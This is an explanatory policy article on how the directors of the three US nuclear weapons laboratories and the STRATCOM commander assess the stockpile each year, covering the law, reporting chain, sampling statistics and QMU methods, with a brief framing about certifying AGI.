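# The annual nuclear stockpile assessments by weapons laboratory directors, and what they suggest for certifying AGI

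## Why contractor employees assess the nuclear stockpile

Federal law requires an annual assessment of whether each type of US nuclear weapon is still safe and would still work. Four people make it. One is the commander of Strategic Command, the military officer responsible for the country's strategic nuclear forces. The others are the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national security laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and monitor them as they age. All four must also judge whether the United States needs an underground nuclear test to resolve a doubt about a weapon. Their reports go to the President and then to Congress.

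The three directors work for private companies, not the government. Each company runs a laboratory under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. A similar situation could arise with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The staff who know an AI system best work for the company that built it, so a government that wanted someone to vouch for the system before further training or release would probably have to turn to them. How usable the nuclear arrangement is as a model depends a good deal on how it came about.

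### The laboratories

A nuclear warhead has a nuclear explosive package and nonnuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon. The package's case encloses a primary, which is a plutonium "pit" surrounded by high explosive, and a secondary, which may contain uranium, lithium and other materials. As the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) explains, Los Alamos and Livermore have between them designed the explosive package of every US nuclear weapon. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, dates from 1943 and Livermore, in California, from 1952. Sandia, which has sites in both states, designs and tests the nonnuclear parts and makes sure the whole weapon works with the missile or aircraft that carries it.

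Two laboratories are therefore responsible for each weapon type. In 2007 Los Alamos and Sandia shared the B61 bombs and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads, while Livermore and Sandia shared the B83 bomb and the W62, W80 and W87 warheads. This list comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Responsibility can also move between laboratories, as it did when Livermore took over the W80 from Los Alamos in 2005, so a director may have to be responsible for a warhead that a rival laboratory designed.

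### Private operators on government sites

The government owns all three laboratories and private contractors run them, an arrangement officials call government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. It began with the Manhattan Project. According to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, the Corps of Engineers awarded contracts to attract and keep the scientists it needed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then authorized the new Atomic Energy Commission to have private organizations operate government facilities. NNSA, which Congress created in 2000, now handles the commission's weapons work and uses such contracts at all eight of its sites.

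NNSA says that the government sets the objectives and the contractor supplies the best practices of the private sector. NNSA is not a neutral judge of how well its own contracting model works, but the staffing figures show how much the agency relies on contractors. Its headquarters and field offices have around 2,000 federal employees, a number that Congress caps. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 57,000 people do nuclear weapons work across the sites, about 33,000 of them at the three laboratories.

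Contractor employees assess the stockpile mainly because the people who design American nuclear weapons and study how they age have worked for contractors since the 1940s. A federal office that wanted to form its own view from scratch would have to hire these people or ask them.

Triad National Security, whose members are the research organization Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, operates Los Alamos. Thom Mason is both the laboratory's director and Triad's president and chief executive, according to his official biography (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Thomas (Thom) Mason*). Lawrence Livermore National Security, a consortium that includes the University of California, Battelle, the engineering company Bechtel and the nuclear supplier BWX Technologies, operates Livermore. Kim Budil is both the laboratory's director and the consortium's president (Council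 on Competitiveness, *Dr. Kimberly S. Budil*).

National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), a Honeywell subsidiary, operates Sandia. Laura McGill has been laboratories director since May 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' notice of her appointment, *National security leader Laura J. McGill named next director of Sandia Labs*, mentions no separate post for her at NTESS. It quotes the chair of the NTESS board, who was then also a division president at Honeywell Aerospace. Honeywell has since split in two, with Honeywell Aerospace becoming a separate company in June 2026 (Honeywell Aerospace, 2026). Slides from September 2026 by Sandia's chief operating officer, David Gibson (2026), still list Honeywell International as the owner of NTESS.

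Working for such an operator differs somewhat from working for an ordinary company. In an information statement for investors before the split, Honeywell excluded about 20,000 workers at Sandia and at a weapons plant in Kansas City from its aerospace headcount. It noted that it manages these sites under contract and does not control their human resources policies. The government also keeps the sites when the contracts expire. NNSA lists end dates of April 30, 2027 for Sandia, October 31, 2028 for Los Alamos and September 30, 2031 for Livermore, with an option to extend the Livermore contract by one year. NNSA provisionally plans to hold the next competition for Sandia in fiscal year 2036, but the Secretary of Energy would first have to approve an extension.

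### The end of testing

Between July 1945 and September 1992, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear test explosions. Weapon designers valued underground tests because they checked the nuclear device as a whole. Instruments measured whether the primary and then the secondary performed as the design required. Each test destroyed the device, so engineers had to infer from it how others of its type would perform. Even so, GAO describes underground testing as a critical component of how the laboratories evaluated and certified warheads in those years.

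In 1992 Congress passed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, and President Bill Clinton extended it in 1993. Around the same time, Congress and the executive branch stopped ordering new warhead designs and shifted the weapons complex to maintaining existing warheads. Those warheads would now age in storage, and nobody could explode one to find out how aging had affected it.

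The Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993, at the direction of the President and Congress, on the idea that scientists who understood a weapon's physics well enough could predict its behavior without setting it off. They study different parts of the problem separately. Some experiments use high explosives to study how materials move and compress. "Subcritical" experiments at the Nevada test site use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Livermore studies fusion with the lasers of its National Ignition Facility. The laboratories feed the measurements into supercomputer codes that simulate the inside of an exploding weapon. The production plants take weapons apart and inspect them for signs of aging, so that the assessment can cover a weapon's current condition as well as its original design.

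For fiscal year 2025, NNSA requested nearly $20 billion for all its weapons work, including about $3.2 billion for the research and engineering meant to maintain confidence in the stockpile without explosive tests. No single experiment, simulation or inspection exercises the complete nuclear package as an explosive test did, so someone has to judge whether the combined results justify confidence.

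The director of Los Alamos assesses the stockpile in a yearly letter. Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, writes that the early letters drew heavily on a testing program that was still fresh in the staff's minds. Several were unclassified and only a few pages long. By the mid-2000s the letters were explaining technical content and the new tools for assessing weapons without tests, and in the decade after 2010 they also covered programs to extend weapons' lives or modify them. Mason presents this change as growth in capability, which it partly is. But the letters probably also grew longer because fewer of the staff had seen a weapon tested, so the director could rely less on shared experience and had to write out more of the argument.

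Congress and the executive branch have periodically debated whether stewardship is enough, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy that Congress requires, concluded that much of the stockpile had aged without comprehensive refurbishment and that partial refurbishment no longer served US interests. By 2024 NNSA was running seven programs to modernize warheads. These programs address aging, but they can also introduce parts that have never been tried in a nuclear test, so the directors still need to use judgment.

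### Safeguard F

Clinton ordered the annual assessment as part of an arms control decision. In his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* of August 11, 1995 (Clinton, 1995), he announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. He said that the Secretary of Energy and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent without tests. He admitted that he could not rule out failure, however unlikely, so he tied the stewardship program to a new yearly certification and set conditions, called safeguards, under which the country could join the treaty.

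*Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, from the State Department's International Information Programs, gives the text of the six safeguards. Five commit the United States to maintaining the stewardship program, modern laboratories that can attract and retain scientists, the basic ability to resume testing, research on treaty monitoring, and intelligence on nuclear arsenals worldwide. The sixth, which became known as Safeguard F, provides a way to withdraw from the treaty.

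The secretaries of Defense and Energy receive advice from the laboratory directors, the commander of Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. The secretaries may then inform the President that they can no longer certify a high level of confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type they consider critical to the deterrent. In that case the President, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and conduct whatever tests were necessary. The withdrawal would use a standard treaty clause that lets a country leave to protect its "supreme national interests".

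The wording gave the directors' opinion political weight. A loss of confidence in one critical weapon type is enough, even without proof that the weapon is defective. A director who declined to vouch for a warhead could therefore lead the United States to begin withdrawing from a test ban that, as Clinton pointed out, Eisenhower and Kennedy had both wanted. But vouching too readily could leave the country relying on a weapon that might fail.

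The directors could only advise, though. The secretaries would judge how much the weapon mattered, and the President would decide whether to leave the test ban treaty. Officials told GAO that if a problem ever required a nuclear test, the secretaries, the President and Congress would hear of it immediately, by means other than the annual report. The yearly cycle adds a requirement that each director take a position on every weapon type in his or her charge, even in years when nothing seems to be wrong and it would be easier to say nothing.

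### From a president's order to a statute

In 1996 the Nuclear Weapons Council issued guidance that turned Clinton's announcement into a procedure for the two departments. Clinton had spoken of certification, but the laboratories use that word more narrowly, to mean a finding that a warhead meets the armed forces' performance requirements, can withstand the conditions it will meet between the stockpile and the target, and is compatible with its delivery system. Once certified, a warhead stays certified until the authorities decertify or retire it. Officials therefore call the yearly exercise an assessment, in which they judge whether each type still meets the standards of its original certification.

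Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and submitted it to the Senate in 1997 together with Safeguard F, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Since the United States had not ratified the treaty, Safeguard F's provision for withdrawing from it had lost its original purpose. The testing moratorium and the annual assessment both continued as national policy, and President George W. Bush reaffirmed the assessment in 2001. Congress then made the assessment a legal requirement in section 3141 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2003. After that, a president could no longer end it unless Congress changed the law.

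Congress also required more than the 1996 procedure had. The directors still had to say whether a nuclear test was necessary, but they now also had to identify tests that might be valuable without being necessary, and to judge how ready the country was to carry them out. They had to summarize the findings of "red teams", groups of experts from all three laboratories who challenge the technical work. They also had to state whether the scientific tools used in the assessment and the manufacturing tools used to find and fix faults were adequate.

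Older works cite the provision as section 2525 of Title 50 of the US Code (50 U.S.C. 2525). In December 2025, Congress repealed that section through Public Law 119-60 and put similar provisions in Title 10. The editorial notes in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, an unofficial copy of the current text, record the change. The duty is now at 10 U.S.C. 6117, and it still falls on the head of each national security laboratory, regardless of who employs that person.

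## What the directors must determine and who receives it

On December 18, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the act that moved the provision into Title 10, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). That year's reports had been due on December 1, so the first reports under section 6117 were those due on December 1, 2026. The move did not change the directors' duties. The Government Publishing Office's official text of the old section 2525 lists the same assessments, determinations and statements as the current text on PolicyRisk, in almost the same words.

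### Who assesses which part of a weapon

Every year, each director and the commander of Strategic Command must assess every weapon type in the stockpile, but only "to the extent such official is directly responsible" for its safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness. For the W88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, the director of Los Alamos assesses the nuclear explosive package, the director of Sandia assesses the nonnuclear parts, and the commander judges whether the warhead would do its military job. The director of Livermore does not have to assess the W88, although Livermore staff may serve on the teams that challenge the other laboratories' work.

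Sandia has parts in every weapon, so its director reports on every type. The Los Alamos director reports on fewer. In a 2021 account of the process, Los Alamos National Laboratory counted seven weapon systems in the stockpile. It had designed five of them and assessed four: the B61, W76, W78 and W88. Livermore now assesses the fifth, the W80.

A director therefore never has to vouch for parts that another laboratory understands better, but no laboratory director answers for a complete weapon. Sandia's engineers calculate one reliability figure for each whole warhead or bomb, as GAO described in 2007, but they rely on Los Alamos or Livermore for the explosive package. The commander's report covers the whole weapon, but the commander depends on advisers for most of the technical judgment.

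Congress did not define safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness in the section, so the working definitions come from the departments. The Department of Energy defines reliability as the probability that a weapon will produce its specified yield at the target, assuming it receives the proper inputs. This definition covers the weapon's whole lifetime and all the conditions it should meet between storage and the target. Performance mainly concerns whether the explosive package would still release enough energy. NNSA told GAO that the assessors judge safety by checking whether each weapon type still meets the requirements that applied when the laboratories first certified it.

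Congress set no pass mark either. A director must report "the results" of each assessment, but need not state a level of confidence or classify the weapons as acceptable or unacceptable. At the time of GAO's study, NNSA let each director choose the report's format and organization, as long as the report included what Congress required.

The commander must also summarize the "major assembly releases", the documents under which NNSA releases weapons to the military for use, and comment on a program that keeps weapon designers and engineers in practice. If an assessment finds a weapon type deficient, the commander must discuss which other weapons or stopgap measures could cover its missions.

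### Whether a test is necessary

Each of the four officials must determine whether an underground nuclear test is "necessary" to resolve a problem identified in the assessments. An official who decides that it is must name the specific tests and explain why the alternatives are unavailable or would not resolve the problem. Laboratory officials told GAO that engineers could replace a component or refurbish the weapon, or the government could retire some of the weapons. The military could also accept an exception to its requirements and leave the weapon unchanged.

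Congress thus requires directors to explain their answer only if they think a test is necessary. This could make it too easy to answer no every year while doubts slowly build up, because "necessary" is a high bar. Congress partly dealt with this by also requiring the officials to identify tests that are not necessary but "might have value", and to discuss the value of each. According to the summary sent to the President in March 2006, the laboratory directors and the commander disagreed about the long-term need for tests.

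The officials must then determine how ready the country is to carry out the tests they named, "if directed by the President to do so". To do this, the directors consult laboratory staff who work with the Nevada test site. According to GAO, the directors' lists of high-priority tests also went to NNSA and the site to help them prepare. A Defense Department official told GAO that preparing a test could take 18 months or more.

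Section 6117 gives the directors no power to order or stop a test, and a president may want one for reasons unrelated to a defect. In the fall of 2025 Trump directed the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not this department, tests nuclear weapons. They also noted that some people took Trump to mean nuclear explosions and others, missiles and other delivery systems. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle which he meant. Trump's wording was about what other countries do, which a director's finding that no test is necessary would not address.

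### The adequacy of the tools

Each director's statement on whether the scientific tools are adequate now also covers "cyber assurance", which roughly means confidence that nobody has tampered with the computer systems involved. The statement on the production plants' tools must also include the director's own confidence in those tools.

Laboratory officials told GAO that the scientific tools can be "adequate" even if the laboratories could not answer every question that might come up about the stockpile. They also acknowledged that the directors do not always agree, and in the 2005 cycle the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore reached different conclusions. On manufacturing, in the officials' view, a director has to say only whether the plants' tools are good enough for the laboratory to assess the weapons, and need not judge the production complex as a whole. Laboratory employees who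 work at the plants keep the directors informed.

The report must also summarize the findings of the red teams and of any "dual validation" team, a group from the other design laboratory that evaluates a warhead independently. Finally, it must summarize any "significant finding investigation" that began or was active in the previous year and for which the director's laboratory is at least partly responsible. The laboratories open these investigations when an inspection or test reveals a problem that may need further work. GAO did not mention the summaries of dual validation and of the investigations, or the reference to cyber assurance, when it listed the required contents in 2007, so Congress probably added them later. The summary of investigations is useful because a director can no longer give a favorable overall verdict and omit an open problem.

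### What gets in the way of a sound judgment

All four officials must identify and discuss "any matter having an adverse effect" on their ability to make the assessment accurately. In 2007 GAO listed this duty only for the commander, but the current text applies it to everyone who submits a report.

A weapon type can appear sound simply because inspectors have examined too few examples of it. GAO described how limited capacity at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble weapons and take them apart for inspection, had contributed to a backlog of inspections. NNSA officials said that such backlogs affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment. A director with a similar backlog today should report it even if no inspected weapon has shown a fault.

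The duty still depends on the director's candor, because Section 6117 sets no penalty for omissions and nobody else is as well placed to know what the director was unsure about. The director must also explain the obstacle without seeming to lobby. In its instructions in the 2000s, NNSA warned the laboratories not to use their technical reports to advocate particular upgrades, facilities or technologies. The warning is reasonable, but saying that a tool is inadequate is often also an argument for buying a better one.

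### From the director to Congress

Laura McGill signed Sandia's 2025 letter on September 22, in her first year as director (Sandia Lab News, *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'*). The letter then went to the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright. She signed ten weeks before the deadline, which does not seem unusual, since her predecessor, James Peery, also signed in September in 2023 (Sandia Lab News, *Labs director signs annual stockpile assessment letter*).

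The legal timetable for such a letter has four dates:

- By **December 1**, the director must submit the report to the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Weapons Council. The commander submits a separate report to the Secretary of Defense and the Council.
- By **February 1**, the two secretaries must send every report to the President "without change". They add their own conclusions about the stockpile and may add comments.
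- By **March 15**, the President must forward all of this to Congress, with any comments.
- By **March 30**, if the President has not done so, the three directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees on their reports.

The secretaries can disagree with a director, but they must include the director's own words with their disagreement, so the President and Congress see both views. For McGill's letter, the dates were February 1, 2026, for the President and March 15, 2026, for Congress.

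The March 30 briefing is an unusual provision. If a president did not forward the package by March 15, the three laboratory directors, who are employed by private companies, would have to brief the congressional committees on classified judgments that the White House had not passed on. The committees would not get the documents themselves, which makes the briefing a weaker remedy. The rule covers a president who misses the deadline but does not mention secretaries who miss theirs. The briefing duty would probably still apply in that case, since nothing would have reached Congress by March 15, but the text is less clear.

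GAO did not describe this fallback in 2007, but it was in the U.S. Code by 2015. Congress has also moved the secretaries' March 1 deadline a month earlier. The President now has six weeks to review the package instead of two, and the secretaries and the Council have a month less for their work.

Everything that goes to the President and Congress under these rules must be "in classified form only", with the classification level of each portion marked, and Congress made no provision for an unclassified summary. Outsiders must rely on remarks such as McGill's comment that she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile", and they cannot check whether she expressed equal confidence in every weapon in her letter. The secrecy keeps a frank list of weaknesses from adversaries, but it also means that only people with clearances can tell whether a director has been frank. The article on McGill's letter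 seems to be the latest public account of a signing. No account of the 2026 letters appears to have come out by early December 2026, although the deadline for submitting them had passed.

### How the reports came together in GAO's 2007 study

GAO reviewed the 2005 and 2006 assessment cycles, so the details below describe the process as it was then, though its general structure has probably stayed the same. GAO found that a cycle took about 14 months, and Los Alamos gave nearly the same figure in 2021. Los Alamos also said that more than 1,000 of its staff contributed and that the assessment behind the director's letter was about 100 pages long.

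Since a cycle lasts longer than a year, each one overlapped with the next. GAO counted seven kinds of report:

| Report | Who wrote it | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment report, one for each weapon type | Technical staff at Sandia and at Los Alamos or Livermore | The laboratory directors and the Council |
| Red team report | Experts from all three laboratories | The director of the laboratory under review |
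| Director's report | Each laboratory director | The two secretaries and the Council |
| Advisory team report | Strategic Command's outside experts | The commander and both departments |
| Commander's report | The commander of Strategic Command | The two secretaries and the Council |
| Project officers' report, one for each weapon type | A joint group from the two departments | The Council |
| Report on Stockpile Assessments | The Council, for the two secretaries | The President, then Congress |

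In the 2005 cycle, laboratory staff did the technical analysis between December 2004 and July 2005. A program manager for each weapon type was responsible for the content of its annual assessment report, and dozens of scientists and engineers helped to write and review it. Each report went through three to five drafts, and staff at the other laboratories, NNSA officials and the project officers read and commented on them. The directors and the commander finished their own reports by the middle of October. From 2006, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore also heard their staffs present the results together, so that each could compare the two laboratories' findings before writing.

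The commander relied mainly on a team of outside experts, most of them retired from the laboratories and the military. Each June the team held a conference that lasted about a week. Officials told GAO that this was the only time everyone involved in the assessment met to discuss each weapon at a technical level. The team then reported how confident it was in each weapon type, whether it thought a test was warranted and where it disagreed with the laboratories or NNSA. In a separate report, the commander stated whether confidence in each type's reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

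The Council's staff wrote an executive summary and a joint letter for the two secretaries to sign, and attached the unaltered reports of the directors and the commander. The joint letter had to state whether any of these officials had concluded that a test was technically required, even if only one had. Before signing, the Secretary of Energy received a long briefing from the three directors and senior NNSA officials. The Secretary of Defense had no formal briefing and relied on staff to raise any issues.

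People disagreed about whether the summary was worth the trouble. It took more than five months to write and passed through three levels of review. NNSA officials said they had briefed the Secretary of Energy months before it was ready. A laboratory official complained that it repeated technical information without explaining how to understand it. But congressional staff and a former National Security Council official said it helped them spot issues and compare conclusions from year to year. Staff at the Council and in Congress added that dropping the summary would not save much time, because getting both secretaries' signatures took so long.

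The readers have the better case, because the summary showed them disagreements that they could otherwise have found only by comparing several classified reports. The summary also creates a risk, because the rule against changing the directors' reports does not cover it, and it is the part a busy reader is most likely to finish. If the Council's staff left a director's reservation out of the summary, the President could miss it even though the director's report arrived unchanged.

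### Assessment and certification

A warhead keeps its certification from year to year, while each annual assessment covers its current condition. If inspectors found a component aging faster than expected, the director could report less confidence in the warhead that year, but it would remain certified. Section 6117 does not require anyone to withdraw a weapon after a poor assessment. The secretaries, the President and Congress learn of the problem and decide what to do.

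The laboratories' own publications do not consistently distinguish "assessment" from "certification." Sandia's 2025 article calls the yearly exercise a "certification" of the stockpile, while the 2023 article describes a process that "evaluates" the weapons. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Chapter 602* does little to clarify the difference. It covers assessments in section 6117 and the form of "certifications regarding the safety or reliability" of the stockpile in section 6118. Judging by its title, section 6118 uses "certification" in something like Clinton's sense, a statement of confidence in the stockpile, rather than in the laboratories' technical sense.

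Assessing a warhead is easily confused with certifying it, because a director who reports that it still meets its original standards comes close to certifying it again. But "certify" suggests a yes or no, and perhaps a guarantee. In an assessment, a director can also report that a weapon still meets its requirements by a smaller margin than before, or that an investigation has not finished.

### Problems that cannot wait

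A letter signed in late September may not reach Congress until mid-March, almost six months later, and the technical work behind it is older still. If a director learned of a serious fault in January, the yearly report would not be due to the Secretary of Energy until December 1 or to Congress until the following March. Officials told GAO that the reports describe the stockpile over a particular period and are a poor way to raise anything urgent.

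The U.S. Code's *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories* (10 U.S.C. 6124) requires a faster report when a difficulty at a laboratory or production plant has "a significant bearing on confidence" in the safety or reliability of a weapon. The head of the laboratory or plant must report the difficulty to the NNSA administrator "as soon as practicable" after discovering it. The administrator then has ten days to send the report, with comments, to the President, the two secretaries and the congressional defense committees.

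Congress has to wait for the President to forward the annual package, but not an urgent report. The duty to make urgent reports also covers the heads of the production plants, who write no annual assessment. A problem can qualify even if it has nothing to do with nuclear testing. For example, a manufacturing fault that undermined confidence in a weapon would have to be reported even if engineers already knew how to repair it.

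The reporting process is weakest at the start, where the laboratory director must decide whether a difficulty is significant enough to report. The administrator has a fixed deadline, but the director has only to report "as soon as practicable". Early evidence of a fault is often ambiguous, and a director might reasonably want another experiment before alarming the President, but the section does not specify how long the director may wait.

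An urgent report must also go into that year's annual package, where the President and Congress can read it alongside the director's overall assessment. If the problem required a nuclear test, the yearly reports would probably cover it before the test took place. The Defense Department official who gave GAO the figure of 18 months or more pointed out that preparing a test would probably take longer than an assessment cycle.

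## How evidence becomes a personal judgment

A director's view of a warhead, whether in a yearly letter or an urgent report, starts at the Pantex plant, where workers take apart a random selection of weapons from the active stockpile each year. *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021) describes what happens next. Engineers inspect the outside of every component and image the inside, and these parts can go back into the stockpile. They then choose a few weapons for destructive tests, which reveal more but destroy the parts. The site that makes a component usually does the destructive tests on it, so Los Alamos examines detonators and plutonium pits.

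Engineers also test-fly weapons with the nuclear package replaced by instruments that transmit data (NNSA, 2022). On the ground, a Sandia machine called the "superfuge" applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at once. Laura McGill told Sandia Lab News that hardware reacts differently when these stresses are combined, so a part that passed each test separately could still fail.

In a significant finding investigation, the laboratories must work out what caused a problem, how much of the stockpile has it and how it affects the weapon's safety, performance and reliability. GAO explained in 2007 that the yearly technical report on each weapon type describes the effect of these investigations and of any backlog in inspections. Small samples make it hard to tell how much of the stockpile has a fault.

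### What a clean sample can show

An older Sandia Lab News article put the yearly sample at 11 weapons of each type, and Los Alamos National Laboratory once put it at about ten. For the 2025 assessment, Sandia said only that at least one of each weapon system went through Pantex.

Suppose inspectors examine n randomly chosen weapons and find none with a particular defect. If a fraction p of the stockpile had the defect, the chance of drawing n clean weapons would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher defect rate, a clean sample would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

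| Weapons examined, all clean | 95% upper bound on the defect rate | Chance of catching a defect in 10% of weapons | Chance of catching a defect in 1% of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 69% | 10% |
| 22 | 13% | 90% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% | 63% |

These figures assume that the stockpile is much larger than the sample and that inspectors never overlook a defect in a weapon they examine. The middle row matches a Los Alamos engineer's statement to Coggeshall that two years of sampling has a 90 percent chance of detecting a defect present in 10 percent of the weapons. The same sampling would miss a defect present in 1 percent of the weapons about 80 percent of the time.

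Analysts can pool several years of results. Eleven clean weapons a year for ten years would bring the upper bound down to 2.7 percent, but only if a weapon opened nine years ago still represents the ones in service now. Aging makes that doubtful. GAO noted in 2006 that the effects of aging are not always gradual, and a change that began last year would show up only in the latest sample. An upper bound only limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. Engineers who know how a material ages may have good reason to think the rate is far below 24 percent, based on chemistry and experience rather than on the 11 weapons.

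The statistics are better for many nonnuclear parts because Sandia can test the parts themselves in large numbers. Officials at Los Alamos and Livermore told GAO that Sandia could run hundreds of experiments and so did not face "real" uncertainty. Sandia's officials disagreed, saying that they did not have the money to test every component often enough and that they had to vouch for parts under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, which they could not reproduce.

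### The part that nobody can test

The nuclear explosive package is much harder to assess because its stages depend closely on one another and happen very quickly, at temperatures and pressures so extreme that parts of it cannot be tested outside a nuclear explosion. Although there were many past tests, most measured broad results such as yield, and only a few collected data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the package. GAO added that the United States has no complete set of equations that derives the explosion from basic physics.

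Scientists therefore rely on their simulation codes. Where they do not understand a process in detail, they put in an adjustable parameter, or "knob", and set it so that the simulation reproduces important features of past nuclear tests. The codes had four such knobs in 2008, when a National Research Council committee finished studying the laboratories' methods at Congress's request. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the committee's report *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009), describes the four knobs together as the largest gap in scientific understanding of the nuclear explosive process.

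So the old test records are as important as the computers. At Los Alamos, a classified library holds a folder on each test, with drawings of the parts, the layout of the instruments and the data they recorded. Kevin Smale, who coordinated the laboratory's annual assessment, said the assessment started with the library every year. Before the pandemic, more than 100 of the laboratory's weapons scientists and engineers often used the library's records in a single day.

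A simulation may match an old test for the wrong reason. The committee found that the laboratories did not separately estimate several kinds of numerical and coding error, so they could mistake a computational error for an error in the physics, then hide it by adjusting a parameter. It is also hard to know how far a match with one device applies to another. A warhead with forty-year-old parts and some replacements differs somewhat from the device that exploded in Nevada, and the committee knew of no way to measure how similar the two are without relying heavily on expert judgment.

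Designers also rarely tested a device at the point where it would only just work. The codes are therefore based on little direct evidence about where failure begins, which the laboratories need to know to judge how far a weapon is from failing.

### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001, Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common method for making that judgment, called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. Bruce Goodwin and Ray Juzaitis, who then ran the two laboratories' weapons programs, described it in a 2003 white paper. Experts first draw up a "watch list" of the factors most critical to the weapon. For each factor, they estimate the threshold at which the weapon would fail and the value they expect when the weapon is used. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected value and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is the sum of the possible errors in the two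 estimates. The laboratories want M/U to be well above 1.

The National Academies' *Overview* of the method gives an unclassified example. A detonator needs 100 volts to fire, and tests show that this threshold varies by up to 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, so the ratio is about 3.3. Engineers can measure all of these voltages on a bench.

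They cannot do this for the yield of the primary, which must be high enough to set off the secondary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secondary needs a primary yield of 70 units and the simulations predict 100. The prediction could be off by 10 units and the threshold by 5. M is then 30 and U is 15, so M/U is 2. Even if both errors went the wrong way, the primary would deliver 90 units when the secondary needed 75.

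Suppose another group of scientists models the mixing of materials inside the primary differently. Their model also fits the old tests and predicts the same yield, but it shows that the prediction could be off by 20 units. U rises to 25 and the ratio falls to 1.2. In the worst case, the primary would deliver 80 units against a need of 75. The warhead now looks much less secure, although it has not changed and no inspector has found a fault in it.

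The fall from 2 to 1.2 may be worse than it sounds. If the two errors were independent and followed bell curves, with each uncertainty equal to one standard deviation, the chance that the primary would fall short would rise from about 0.4 percent to about 7 percent. The laboratories have good reason not to quote such figures. A bell curve suits random variation between devices, such as small differences in manufacture, but the dispute over mixing is about which model is right, and the right model isn't drawn at random from a population of models.

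Experts therefore choose part of U when they decide which inputs to vary in the simulations and over what range. The width of that range largely determines how widely the results vary. In the results the laboratories showed the committee, analysts had treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely. Experts also choose the threshold. Livermore officials told GAO that no single definition of failure existed, so they used judgment to decide what belonged on their list. Los Alamos officials said much the same about their thresholds.

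The laboratories even defined U differently. For the 2007 assessment, Livermore reported it as one standard deviation and Los Alamos as two, according to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. If the 15 units in the example were one standard deviation, Los Alamos's convention would double them to 30 and halve the ratio from 2 to 1. The laboratories also set the minimum primary yield differently. Los Alamos required enough to bring the weapon's total yield above 80 percent, presumably of its intended value, and Livermore required 90 percent. Livermore's stricter threshold lowered its ratios by shrinking its margins, but its narrower definition of uncertainty raised them. A reader who compared a Livermore warhead with a Los Alamos one by ratio alone could easily have ranked them wrongly.

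### From parts to a whole weapon

Strategic Command uses Sandia's overall reliability figure for each weapon type to plan for war. According to Sandia's *Nuclear weapon reliability evaluation methodology*, the lab's analysts predict the reliability of a proposed design and then keep updating the assessment for as long as the weapon is in the stockpile.

In a simple case, the weapon works only if every part works, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each part works. If the arming system works 99 percent of the time, the firing system 98 percent and the explosive package 99.5 percent, the weapon works 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 of the time, or about 96.5 percent. This assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails.

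For a single weapon with such reliable parts, the assumption makes little difference. The weapon would work 96.5 percent of the time if the failures never coincided, and 98 percent if they coincided as often as possible. It is riskier to assume that each part's figure still holds when the others are performing badly. A firing system that barely works may give the explosive package a weaker start than the 99.5 percent figure allows for.

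Whether failures are independent matters much more between weapons. The committee compared two hypothetical stockpiles. In one, sloppy manufacture means that 10 percent of the devices will fail. In the other, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure of a material property, and there is a 10 percent chance that every device will fail. In either case, a single weapon has a 90 percent chance of working. Assigning two weapons to a target raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent in the first stockpile but leaves it at 90 percent in the second. Because a reliability of 90 percent could describe either stockpile, the committee recommended that the laboratories consider reporting a probability for each possible failure rate, as risk analysts do for nuclear reactors.

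The explosive package's figure also has the weakest foundation. Los Alamos and Livermore use QMU to support it, but they told GAO in 2006 that they did not try to convert their margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that the package would work. In 2004, an NNSA advisory panel had reported seeing no evidence that a method for doing so existed, even in principle. The package's figure therefore probably includes judgment before Sandia multiplies anything, and the final percentage does not show how much.

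### The argument over QMU

By 2006 NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile. GAO agreed that QMU was promising but found that it was still at an early stage. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had reached a similar conclusion in its own review (Eardley, 2005). It also found that scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether expert judgment was an integral part of QMU.

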